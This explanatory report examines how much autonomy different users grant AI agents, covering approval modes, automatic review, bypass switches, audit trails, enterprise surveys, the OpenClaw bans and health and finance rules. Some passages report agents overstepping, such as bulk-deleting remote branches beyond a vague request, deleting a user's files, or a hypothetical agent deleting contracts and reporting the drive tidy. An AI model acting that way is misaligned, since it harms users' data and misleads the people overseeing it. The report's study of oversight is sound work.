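# How much autonomy hobbyists, developers and enterprises want from AI agents, and whose preference sets the defaults

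## What does a customer choose when choosing an agent's autonomy?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task in steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, picks each step, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result to the model. This means an agent can delete a file or send a payment, as well as produce text like a chatbot. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do before a person has to agree, and the companies that sell agents let customers decide much of this. Many hobbyists and software developers switch the checks off so they can get on with their work. Many large companies, especially in regulated industries, want a person's consent, limits that staff can't change and a record of what happened.

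Users can also end up with an agent without deliberately choosing one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to sell its chat window and Cowork, its agent for office work, separately. In October 2026 it merged them for its large corporate customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026), every conversation now starts as a chat, and Claude continues in the cloud if the task turns out to need code or files.

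### One task, run three ways

An office worker tells an agent to "clear the old files off the shared drive", a cloud folder that forty colleagues also use. The agent has to work out what "old" means, find the files that fit and remove them. Suppose it decides that "old" means any file nobody has opened for two years, which includes a folder of signed contracts.

One choice is to have the worker approve each step. An approval is a person's consent to one action or plan, given before the agent carries it out. Looking at files mostly needs no approval, but deleting them does. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the prompt shows the exact command and, according to Anthropic's documentation, up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands like this one; yes, and switch to automatic review; or no. For a typed command, "don't ask again" saves a rule that carries over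 to later sessions in the same project, so one click can extend consent from a single command to similar ones.

The worker could also approve a plan. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent reads files and proposes changes but normally can't edit anything until the person agrees. Here, the worker would check one list of files instead of answering a long run of prompts. Either way, the contracts survive only if the worker reads what is on the screen and recognises them.

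If the task runs with automatic review, a software check allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person's approval. Anthropic's version is auto mode and OpenAI's is Auto-review. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement from March 2026, named mass file deletion as something the check looks for. Anthropic's current published list of actions to block in Claude Code includes mass deletion on cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began. The check would therefore probably block the agent's first attempt to delete the contracts.

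Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel version of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Auto mode's instructions treat the request as too vague to cover a bulk deletion, because only what the user asked for is authorised, not what the agent chose for itself. The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the review.

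After a block, the agent receives a reason and looks for another route, perhaps moving the files to an archive folder. If the worker does want the files deleted, a general "you can delete things" isn't enough, because Anthropic requires the message to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. That permission normally covers one action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

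Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, instead has its check at the boundary of a sandbox. On a user's own computer, the operating system limits which files and network connections Codex can reach, and a person normally has to approve any action outside those limits. With Auto-review on, a second agent decides whether to approve it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits don't change. Routine work within those limits isn't reviewed.

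Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The agent stayed in the sandbox for 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of those and refused 7. The agent stopped to ask the user after 3 of the refusals, so the feature removed almost all the interruptions, as it was designed to do.

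In bypass mode the agent acts with almost no approvals and no automatic review. Asked to tidy a drive, it can delete contracts it judges to be old and report that the drive is tidy. The contracts are then gone until somebody restores a backup, if there is one. Anthropic and OpenAI both put a warning in the name of the switch. Claude Code's is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, with the alias `--yolo`. The menu for Anthropic's browser extension describes the same three choices more plainly, as "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals".

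A few checks remain even in bypass mode. Claude Code still asks before running a command that it recognises as deleting the user's home directory or the root of the disk, although that prompt can be turned off too. Anthropic tells users to keep the mode for isolated environments, such as a virtual machine without internet access, and a drive that forty people depend on is far from isolated.

Whether an agent must ask before acting is separate from what it can access. Codex's `--yolo` switch removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox, but a user can also turn off every prompt and keep the sandbox. An agent with read-only access to a drive can't delete the contracts stored there, even if the worker using it lets it act without asking.

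### Three settings that people call "the default"

A default is the setting that applies when nobody has chosen one. At the start of a terminal session, Claude Code uses the mode the user typed at launch. If the user didn't type one, it uses the mode from a saved settings file, and if no mode is saved, it uses the built-in default. Confusingly, the manual mode has the configuration value `default`, even though most sessions no longer start in it when nobody has chosen a mode.

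The larger confusion is that people use the word for the answers to three separate questions.

One choice is whether the agent is on at all. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, agents were off at launch in Enterprise workspaces until an administrator enabled them. Anthropic turns Cowork on by default for organisations, except those that have enabled its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A vendor can also turn an agent on later. According to Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*, owners of Team accounts, the plan below Enterprise, had until 1 December 2026 to select "Keep disabled". For most owners who did nothing, the merged chat and agent came on automatically.

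Another choice is whether new tasks start with approvals. On Enterprise plans, most new Cowork tasks begin in "Manually approve". Anthropic lets members switch modes within any session unless their organisation has removed the alternative, so starting in "Manually approve" doesn't guarantee that a task will keep requiring approvals.

Some products also let an organisation make this choice for everyone through an administrator limit, a setting that members cannot override. In Cowork, an owner can remove "Automatically approve" from every member's menu. Codex calls these limits "requirements", and OpenAI uses them internally to keep the agent inside the sandbox (OpenAI, 2026).

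Some limits restrict an agent's tools without changing which actions need approval. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes a control that lets administrators give agents read-only access through a given connection, which would solve the shared-drive problem. Limits can also be set by role. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* describes a Lockdown Mode role that can restrict the agent for a member even if another of that member's roles allows it.

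Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) distinguishes between setting the mode in which everyone's sessions begin and turning auto mode off entirely. An administrator can do either, but only turning auto mode off takes the choice away from the developer. So when a company says that its agents "require approval", it may mean that nobody can avoid approvals, or just that nobody has yet pressed the key that turns them off, which is much less cautious.

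### Consent beforehand, records afterwards

An audit trail is a lasting record of what an agent did, under whose authority and with whose approval. Unlike an approval, it can't stop the deletion, but when a lawyer looks for one of the contracts two months later, it can show who made the request, what the agent deleted, and whether a person or an automatic check allowed it.

OpenAI writes that "control is only half the job." It points out that ordinary computer logs record that a process started or a file changed, leaving security teams to guess why. Codex can export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and the network requests it allowed or refused.

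A customer may want to approve an agent's actions without keeping a record of them, or the reverse. A hobbyist working on family photographs may want to approve every deletion but not need a record. A company that runs agents overnight has nobody awake to approve anything, so it may want a record even more. A bank may insist on both, and someone experimenting on a spare laptop may want neither.

Activity logs also don't always serve as an audit trail. Anthropic lets organisations stream Cowork's activity, including people's approval decisions, into their own security tools, but warns that this does not replace audit logging for compliance. When Cowork runs on a member's own computer, the history stays on that computer. Enterprise administrators can retrieve it but can't yet delete it centrally. Full records tend to come with the organisational versions of a product. OpenAI, for example, supplies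 logs for audits and legal discovery to its Enterprise and Edu customers.

### Who the customers are, and who decides for them

Hobbyists set up and experiment with agents for themselves. Ordinary consumers also use agents for themselves, but as a finished product whose settings they may never open. Professional developers and startups use agents to make a living, mostly on code, where version control lets them inspect and undo bad edits. Large enterprises have many staff working on shared systems, and usually a department responsible for preventing accidents on them. Regulated firms such as banks and hospitals have all of that plus an outside authority that can demand an explanation.

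Hobbyists, developers and enterprises overlap as groups. The same person can be a hobbyist in the evening and a bank's developer in the morning, with opposite settings on the two machines. That is some reason to suspect that the groups differ less in their taste for risk than in what they stand to lose. The groups also don't match product tiers, which are versions of a product that a company sells to different kinds of customer, each with its own prices, defaults and controls. A hobbyist and a freelance programmer can easily be on the same individual plan.

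A hobbyist buys the agent, sets its rules and uses it. In an organisation, these roles are often split among three or more people. OpenAI advises the owners of a new ChatGPT Enterprise workspace to settle security, compliance, logging and network controls before they invite users broadly. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* has a company first assemble a rollout team, with an overall owner, an administrator for staff identities and a separate person responsible for each data source the agent will access. Office workers start using the agent after this setup, with whatever autonomy those people have allowed.

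People within one enterprise may well want different things. The executive who signed the contract was probably paying for saved hours. The security team would rather no agent could delete anything, and the worker wants the drive clear by lunchtime. Even OpenAI, which builds agents, has this problem with its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users there had saved a rule allowing every command that begins with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Python is a general-purpose programming language, so this rule allows nearly anything. A statement such as "enterprises want approvals" therefore depends a good deal on who in the enterprise answered.

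An AI company still has to ship its product with default settings. Does it choose them to suit hobbyists, developers, security teams or itself? Can it serve everyone by giving each kind of customer a separate tier, or do the least cautious users shift the defaults for everyone else?

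## How much autonomy do hobbyists, developers and consumers take when they are free to choose?

Programmers are the best group to start with because they have been able to choose for some time and Anthropic tracks what they choose. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it edited a file or ran most commands. Developers who worked without approvals had usually made some effort to do so, which is better evidence of what they wanted than keeping a default would be.

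### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sets of records. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow a piece of work from start to finish. They also sampled 998,481 individual actions from Anthropic's API, through which other companies build agents on its models. That sample covered thousands of customers, but the researchers couldn't join the actions into whole tasks. Privacy constraints kept them from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so Claude did much of the classifying.

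Newer users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well. People with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

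The people who check least beforehand also step in most. A developer who sees each command before it runs can stop the agent by refusing one. With the prompts off, the developer can stop it only by interrupting it while it works, so some of the rise in interruptions comes from turning off the prompts. Anthropic interprets the pattern as experienced users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

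I think that's plausible, but the evidence for careful watching is fairly thin.

The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Most of these interruptions were meant to steer the agent, and Anthropic acknowledges that they could also reflect experienced people taking on harder tasks. The published curves plot each habit against experience, so they don't establish that the people who skip approvals are the same people who interrupt. An interruption also comes after the agent has started acting, so someone watching an agent clear a shared drive might stop it halfway, when it had already deleted the first folders.

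The rise from 20% to 40% may also overstate how much trust grew. Cautious people may have used the agent less or given up, which would raise the average without anyone changing their mind. Anthropic counted only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Some of these very heavy users probably did come to trust the agent. As a group, they still kept some manual approval in more than half of their sessions.

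The longest turns also got longer between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Because the growth was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic thinks better models can't be the whole explanation. It suggests that heavy users were also building trust and trying more ambitious work.

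After mid-January the longest runs got somewhat shorter. Anthropic guesses that a doubling of the user base changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned to tightly defined work after a holiday spent on hobby projects. If the second guess is right, the same people may give an agent more autonomy on a hobby project than at work, but the study doesn't separate hobbyists from professionals.

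### Developers wave commands through and send plans back

In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company took this as a sign that many people click without reading. A high approval rate doesn't prove that by itself, because an attentive reviewer will also approve nearly all commands if nearly all of them are safe. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get bored, approved 99% of the requests in that company's snapshot.

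The comparison with plans is more telling, because users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and they couldn't do that without looking at them. The two rates don't measure the same kind of refusal, though, since a rejected plan may only mean "yes, but do this part differently".

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

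People who knew more about the task also handed over more of it at a time. A typical instruction from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. Expertise here meant knowledge of the task, so an accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert. The gap appeared within every kind of work studied. It suggests that some delegation comes from competence, because people who can say precisely what they want and recognise when they haven't got it have less reason to inspect each command.

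Developers' settings files are less reassuring. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Five percent allowed all shell commands, and another 43% had rules allowing whole programming languages, like the Python rule that some OpenAI staff had saved. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

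Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had at some point either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% includes both people who once got tired of approving the same test command and people who always run the agent in bypass mode.

### Why do developers turn approvals off?

Developers seem to want agents to have autonomy over how they do the work, but much less over what they set out to do. The rise in auto-approval with experience would also fit a simpler explanation, that developers just want agents to act alone. But then they should loosen their control over everything, including plans, and prefer bypass mode even to an automatic review that rarely interrupts them. The rejected plans and the 70% of planning decisions that people keep for themselves don't fit that explanation.

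Another explanation is fatigue with badly chosen prompts. If so, users would drop the checks that are most disruptive and least informative, and keep those worth reading. They would also accept a replacement that prompts them less often, even if it sometimes refuses an action. The gap between prompts and plans fits this explanation. In an Anthropic test with paid participants, people also caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

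According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. The automatic reviewer had refused at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, and the company kept using auto mode. This is a customer story in a product announcement, so it calls for some caution. But engineers who mainly objected to any limit on the agent would have had little reason to like a reviewer that still blocks some actions.

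Some developers may also turn approvals off because they work on an isolated machine, where a mistake does little damage. If so, bypass mode should be common on disposable machines and rare on computers that hold anything valuable, and the same person should switch settings between them. Anthropic recommends using bypass mode this way. Its 25% figure doesn't separate isolated machines from ordinary laptops, so sensible practice could account for much of it or hardly any.

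However, isolation is a poor explanation for the standing rules. Bypass mode has almost no prompts, so someone who writes a rule to silence them is working in a mode that still requires approval, quite possibly on their everyday computer. Some of these people may also have given the agent more autonomy than they meant to, by allowing every Python command when they only wanted to stop approving one script.

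Fatigue seems to be the best single explanation for the approval figures, though a real but limited wish for autonomy also contributes. Usage data since August 2026 could test this, because Anthropic then made auto mode the default on its individual and Team plans and stopped charging those users for the extra computing it needs. If developers had been using bypass mode mainly to avoid prompts, its share of sessions should have fallen sharply after the change. If the share is still near a quarter, many of those developers either work on isolated machines or don't want anything that can block their agent's actions.

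### The people missing from Anthropic's figures

All of these numbers come from one company's customers, mostly using one product to write software. They exclude people who distrust agents too much to install one and people who chose a rival for its looser or stricter controls. They also include employees, and administrators may have limited some of those employees' choices, so the averages don't describe only people who were free to choose.

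The sessions are also interactive, with a person taking part. Anthropic left non-interactive use out of its June study but says it is a substantial share of activity. That omission matters here because agents that run unattended are among the most autonomous.

Agent use appears more cautious in Anthropic's API records, which cover a wider range of products. In the sample, 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approvals, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, perhaps because approving hundreds of steps one at a time is impractical. Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true levels of involvement are probably lower.

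Evidence from outside Anthropic's logs is consistent with this. The company cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in production tend to be simple and to work under human supervision. But a developer could reasonably be stricter with an agent built for customers than with one running on their own laptop.

### Hobbyists went looking for an agent without limits

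Fatigue with Claude Code's prompts can't easily explain the enthusiasm for OpenClaw, a free agent that the developer Peter Steinberger first released as ClawdBot. Its users give it tools to act on their computers and online, so it can read their messages, send emails, order concert tickets and book restaurants. In February, Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that it had attracted a devoted following within a few weeks.

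The lack of restrictions was a large part of the appeal. Ben Seri, a cofounder of the security company Zafran, told Goldman that "the only rule is that it has no rules". Users could customise the agent more or less however they wanted. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that giving such a system more access makes it more fun and interesting for users, but also more dangerous.

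Much of that danger comes from the way OpenClaw uses "skills", add-ons that let it open files, browse the web or run commands. People decide when to use an ordinary app, but OpenClaw decides for itself when to use a skill and how to combine several, so a small mistake in its permissions can spread. Shea-Blymyer described an agent that visits a restaurant's booking page while it also has access to a calendar full of personal information. If the page is malicious, the harm could extend beyond the reservation to that information.

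OpenClaw's devoted following is the clearest sign of a real appetite for autonomy among the groups here. No employer told these users to install it, and its freedom to act was a reason to choose it over more restricted products. But the following doesn't show how many hobbyists want this much autonomy, because it consists of people who like an agent with no rules and excludes those who read about the risks and stayed away.

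It's also doubtful that everyone who took the risk understood it. OpenClaw's documentation includes security pages, but Shea-Blymyer thought most average users were unlikely to fully understand the problems. Knowing the field doesn't guarantee safety either. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and her account of the agent deleting files from her Mac went viral (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

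Seri expected large companies to adopt anything like OpenClaw much more slowly. Shea-Blymyer was glad that hobbyists were trying it first, because their experiments would reveal failures before an enterprise had to deal with them.

### Consumers have adopted agents that still ask

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots, which offer consumers a more restrained version of the same idea. Both are personal agents that work in the background on tasks such as travel, bills and email. Users don't have to assemble tools or write permission rules first.

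Meta (2026) describes two layers of control in Muse. A separate agent called Sentinel, which runs on the same cloud machine, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse also asks the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users can choose whether Muse may only read their mail or also send messages, and can see a record of what it has done and plans to do. Meta executives told Axios that asking about every small action can lead people to approve by reflex, so lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised go ahead without another prompt.

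OpenAI is similarly careful with money. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The agent gets a payment token instead of the card details. Wallet opened to US subscribers on the Pro plan in November. On 2 December OpenAI extended Wallet to US subscribers on the Plus plan and made Dots available to Plus subscribers worldwide.

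Having to approve purchases and emails evidently hasn't kept large numbers of people from using Muse. Within weeks of its launch, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way, according to internal data behind The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

That doesn't mean consumers like the approvals. Someone who would let a dot spend $30 without asking can't choose that in Wallet, which requires a security check. OpenAI told Steele that it expects users to delegate more over time, but a company's expectation about its own product is weak evidence of demand. Axios treated it as an open question whether mainstream consumers are willing to hand over more access.

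Some settings let consumers choose how much autonomy to grant. In ChatGPT, OpenAI lets users decide whether a connected app may only be read, may take low-risk actions or may take every available action, though some risky actions can still require review. Dots also have custom rules, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI and Meta could measure the share of people who pick the widest permission and the share who return to a narrower one after a mistake. Those figures would be much better evidence of how much autonomy consumers want than the number of accounts.

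Enthusiasm for these products may also have little to do with approvals. Both companies stress that their agents are proactive, meaning they look for useful work before anyone asks. An agent can do that and still wait for consent, so the consumer can get nearly all the benefit while giving up very little control. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-matching policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

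*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) gives a first-hand account of this appeal. Ortiz, a technology reporter and self-described sceptic about agents, clicked the Dots tab at random and set one up. Without further input, it began sending notifications about things it had found, which amazed Ortiz. Ortiz does not mention wanting fewer approvals or choosing a level of autonomy, and a person who starts using an agent this way gets whatever level OpenAI has picked.

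## What do enterprises and regulated firms ask for?

Anthropic can count how often developers skip approvals, but most of the evidence on large organisations comes from surveys in which managers describe their own departments. Those managers may not know what their staff have switched on, and some of the companies behind the surveys also sell agents or advice about agents.

The surveys generally show that companies let agents handle minor work alone well before they let them work on anything that could lose a customer or attract a regulator's attention. It's less clear how much more autonomy companies will allow, and the most dramatic recent figure is less reliable than it looks.

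### Changes to live systems

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 140 people in August 2026 about how their organisations test and release AI agents. One question was whether an agent that passed an automated test could change production systems, the live systems customers depend on, without a person reviewing the change.

In Plumb (2026), *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, 27% of all respondents said their organisations already let some low-risk agents make production changes. Another 20% were building towards this within a year, 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future, 16% had no autonomous agents and 2% were unsure.

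The headline figures exclude the 16% of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Among these, 56% allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them, down from 75% in July, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

| VentureBeat's respondents | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow unreviewed production changes or are building towards them (organisations with autonomous agents) | 75% | 56% |
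| The same, among final decision-makers on AI purchases | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval (organisations with autonomous agents) | 20% | 42% |
| Use OpenAI's own evaluation tools | 31% | 59% |
| Expect human review to be their fastest-growing reliability investment | 31% | 30% |

Two samples like these can't establish whether the apparent sudden loss of confidence extends across the whole market. August's 56% is based on about 118 people, so the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way even if VentureBeat had drawn them at random. Respondents in both waves were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and July's group was separate from August's.

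Plumb reports that the rise from 20% to 42% was statistically significant, meaning that two random samples from the same population would be unlikely to differ this much. But the test can't rule out that the figure rose because different kinds of company answered in July and August.

VentureBeat checked whether a change in respondents' job titles explained the drop. Final decision-makers made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August, but the drop also appeared within that group, so job titles can't fully explain it. Other differences between the samples could still matter. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools almost doubled in a month, which Plumb treats as growing adoption. Large companies rarely take up a supplier's tool that fast, and a simpler explanation is that August's respondents worked at different kinds of companies. Spending plans also hardly changed. If many of these companies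 had just decided to keep people in charge of releases, more of them might have expected to spend extra on human review.

Two-thirds of respondents in VentureBeat's June wave allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them, according to results published in Machine Learning Times. If VentureBeat calculated that share the same way each time, it went from about 67% to 75% to 56% within a few months, though company policy on live systems doesn't usually fluctuate so quickly.

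The August split is more useful than the trend. Over a third of respondents ruled out unreviewed changes, even though they were interested enough in AI to answer a VentureBeat survey. Many could base that decision on recent experience. Among organisations that test agents before release, 61% reported that an agent or another AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of a customer within the past year. In the June wave, only one respondent in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation.

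### Better controls, fewer approvals

EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) draws on a much larger survey that covers more kinds of work. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, and the research company Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders.

EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 83% of surveyed organisations used agents for lower-risk internal work and 60% for tasks involving customers. Agents could make or approve material business decisions at 41% of organisations, initiate financial transactions at 21%, and sign and execute contracts at 19%.

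That is a lot of authority to give agents when only 65% of these organisations said they could halt one or revoke its access immediately, and 52% had real-time oversight of most or all of their agents. Almost all (99%) had seen at least one problem or near miss in the past year that needed someone to step in, but EY didn't ask how serious these were, so many could have been trivial.

EY uses the term "agentic chain of control" for monitoring, detection and recovery that cover most or all of an organisation's agents. Only 6% of respondents reported having it. Of these organisations, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without a person's prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%.

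This fits the idea that many enterprises use approvals in place of controls they don't have yet. A company that can spot a wrong payment within minutes and reverse it has less need for someone to approve each payment.

The evidence that controls lead companies to grant agents more autonomy is suggestive at best. Six percent of the sample is only about 105 organisations, and EY sells advice on governing AI. Companies that are enthusiastic about agents may invest in controls and also grant more autonomy, without the controls being the cause. Even in the best-equipped group, nearly half were unwilling to let an agent handle a financial transaction without approval.

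The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that more than half had AI that could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. The survey covered five types of AI, including older office automation, so it doesn't measure agents alone. For chatbots and virtual agents, the category closest to agents, the share was 59%.

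In the same survey, 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control how their organisation used AI. The same share wanted AI projects authorised faster, and 91% of those people also wanted the process to be more effective. Pogorelec finds it striking that the people who want faster sign-off don't trust the process. But this sign-off is mostly permission to start using AI for something, rather than approval of an agent's next action. A manager who has waited months for a committee could easily want both faster authorisation and tighter limits on the agent.

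In Vanson Bourne's survey, 45% of respondents ranked strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. Among companies with revenue below $5 billion, 90% said they needed better approval, monitoring and control, compared with 70% of larger companies. The largest firms may already have built more of these controls.

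Staff can use AI very differently from how their managers ask them to. Nearly a third of respondents believed people were using AI in ways the compliance team wouldn't approve of. One mid-level manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to uploading business information to a personal AI app despite understanding the security implications, because blocking access doesn't work, in the manager's view. Surveys would count this manager as an "enterprise" respondent.

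Smaller surveys also point to supervised use. In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders. Only 6% fully trusted agents with core processes, 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work (Fortune, 2025). Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and technology professionals in 177 countries. Workplace use of agents had risen sharply, but most organisations still limited their autonomy, according to *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026).

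HFS Research, working with the outsourcing company Genpact, found that nearly 80% of 545 executives kept agents in assisted or supervised modes, with people approving key decisions. This figure and EY's 41% could both be right, because a company can let an agent settle some material matters and still keep people in charge of the biggest ones.

Many executives expect supervision to loosen. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most of the agents they use to be generally autonomous within four years, with humans overseeing them. That result doesn't show whether the humans would approve actions beforehand or check them afterwards.

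### The OpenClaw bans

Surveys record what managers say, but early in 2026 some organisations had to decide what to do about OpenClaw, the hobbyists' agent with few restrictions, because their employees had started to install it.

A Meta executive told a team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs, according to Hills's *Meta and Other Tech Firms Restrict OpenClaw Use Amid Mounting Security Fears*, which recounts an anonymous interview with the magazine WIRED. The executive feared that the agent could cause a privacy breach in otherwise secure systems. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, lists Meta as a company that banned OpenClaw, but the interview is evidence only of an order from one executive to one team.

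Massive, a startup with about 20 people, was among the first companies to ban it. The ban is a warning against sorting customers by size, since small technology companies are expected to adopt risky new tools. A startup can hold other people's data too, and it may have no security team to contain a mistake.

The broadest restrictions came from China. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices in March warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several organisations had to tell their superiors about copies they had already installed, so that these could be checked and possibly removed. Some employees were also barred from installing the agent on personal phones that used the company's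 network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

Chinese consumers and companies were eagerly experimenting with OpenClaw at the time, so the caution came from particular institutions more than from the country as a whole. The authorities also published advice on using the agent more safely. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes guidelines from the industry ministry's vulnerability database and a separate central bank warning about AI in finance.

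Autonomy was only part of the worry behind these bans. Fortune (2026) listed leaked data, unintended commands and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Employees were also installing OpenClaw themselves, so their employers had no control over its settings and may not have known it was there. A security team would have grounds to ban almost any program with that much access if employees installed it this way, even one that required approval before every step.

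Several vendors bet that companies would accept a similar agent if it were safer. The Information reported in March that Nvidia was developing a platform called NemoClaw and that the AI search company Perplexity had announced its own version. The startup Genspark offered to run the agent on a rented virtual computer in the cloud for $80 or $140 a month. If the agent downloaded malware or wrote bad code, the damage would in theory stay on that machine, which the customer could wipe. A customer with that protection may not want to approve many of the agent's actions.

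### What regulated firms need approvals and records for

Large firms required approvals long before AI. A bank may have one employee enter a payment and another release it, so that neither can steal money or send a wrong payment alone. The second employee also takes responsibility for the decision. An audit trail is for people who weren't there, such as an internal auditor, a regulator or a court.

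The law treats these two needs differently. US health data rules are a good example because they already cover software that acts on records, even though they predate agents by two decades. They apply to hospitals, insurers and other "covered entities", and to the contractors that handle patient data for them.

eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, the section of the federal rules on electronic health records, requires these organisations to limit access to "those persons or software programs that have been granted access rights". A hospital therefore can't let an agent read patient records just because the agent is running on a doctor's computer. Somebody has to have granted the access.

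The hospital must also give each user a unique name or number for tracking, verify that anyone seeking access is who they claim to be, and protect records from improper alteration or destruction. If an agent works under a nurse's login, the log may record the agent's change to a prescription as the nurse's. Giving the agent its own identity, linked to the person it works for, would avoid this confusion.

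The section's audit-control standard requires hardware, software or procedures that "record and examine activity" in systems containing patient data. Another part of the rules requires organisations to review those records regularly, including access reports and reports of security incidents (Hindmand, 2017, *OCR Puts Audit Controls on the Front Burner*). In a newsletter, the US health department described audit trails as records of what both application processes and users do (HHS, 2017).

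These technical safeguards don't require a person to approve each action. A hospital could let an agent update thousands of records overnight and still meet the audit standard, provided it had authorised the access and could reconstruct and examine the changes. It might still want a doctor to approve a new prescription, for medical reasons or because another law requires it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires US stockbrokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years. Rule 3110 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, requires them to have a system for supervising staff, with named people responsible for it. A broker whose agent emails clients would therefore have to keep the emails and put somebody in charge of overseeing them, but that person could review many of them after they were sent.

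By law, some messages need approval before they are sent. FINRA's Rule 2210 generally requires a qualified supervisor to approve material meant for more than 25 retail investors before the firm uses it. An agent could draft a newsletter recommending a fund but couldn't send it without that approval.

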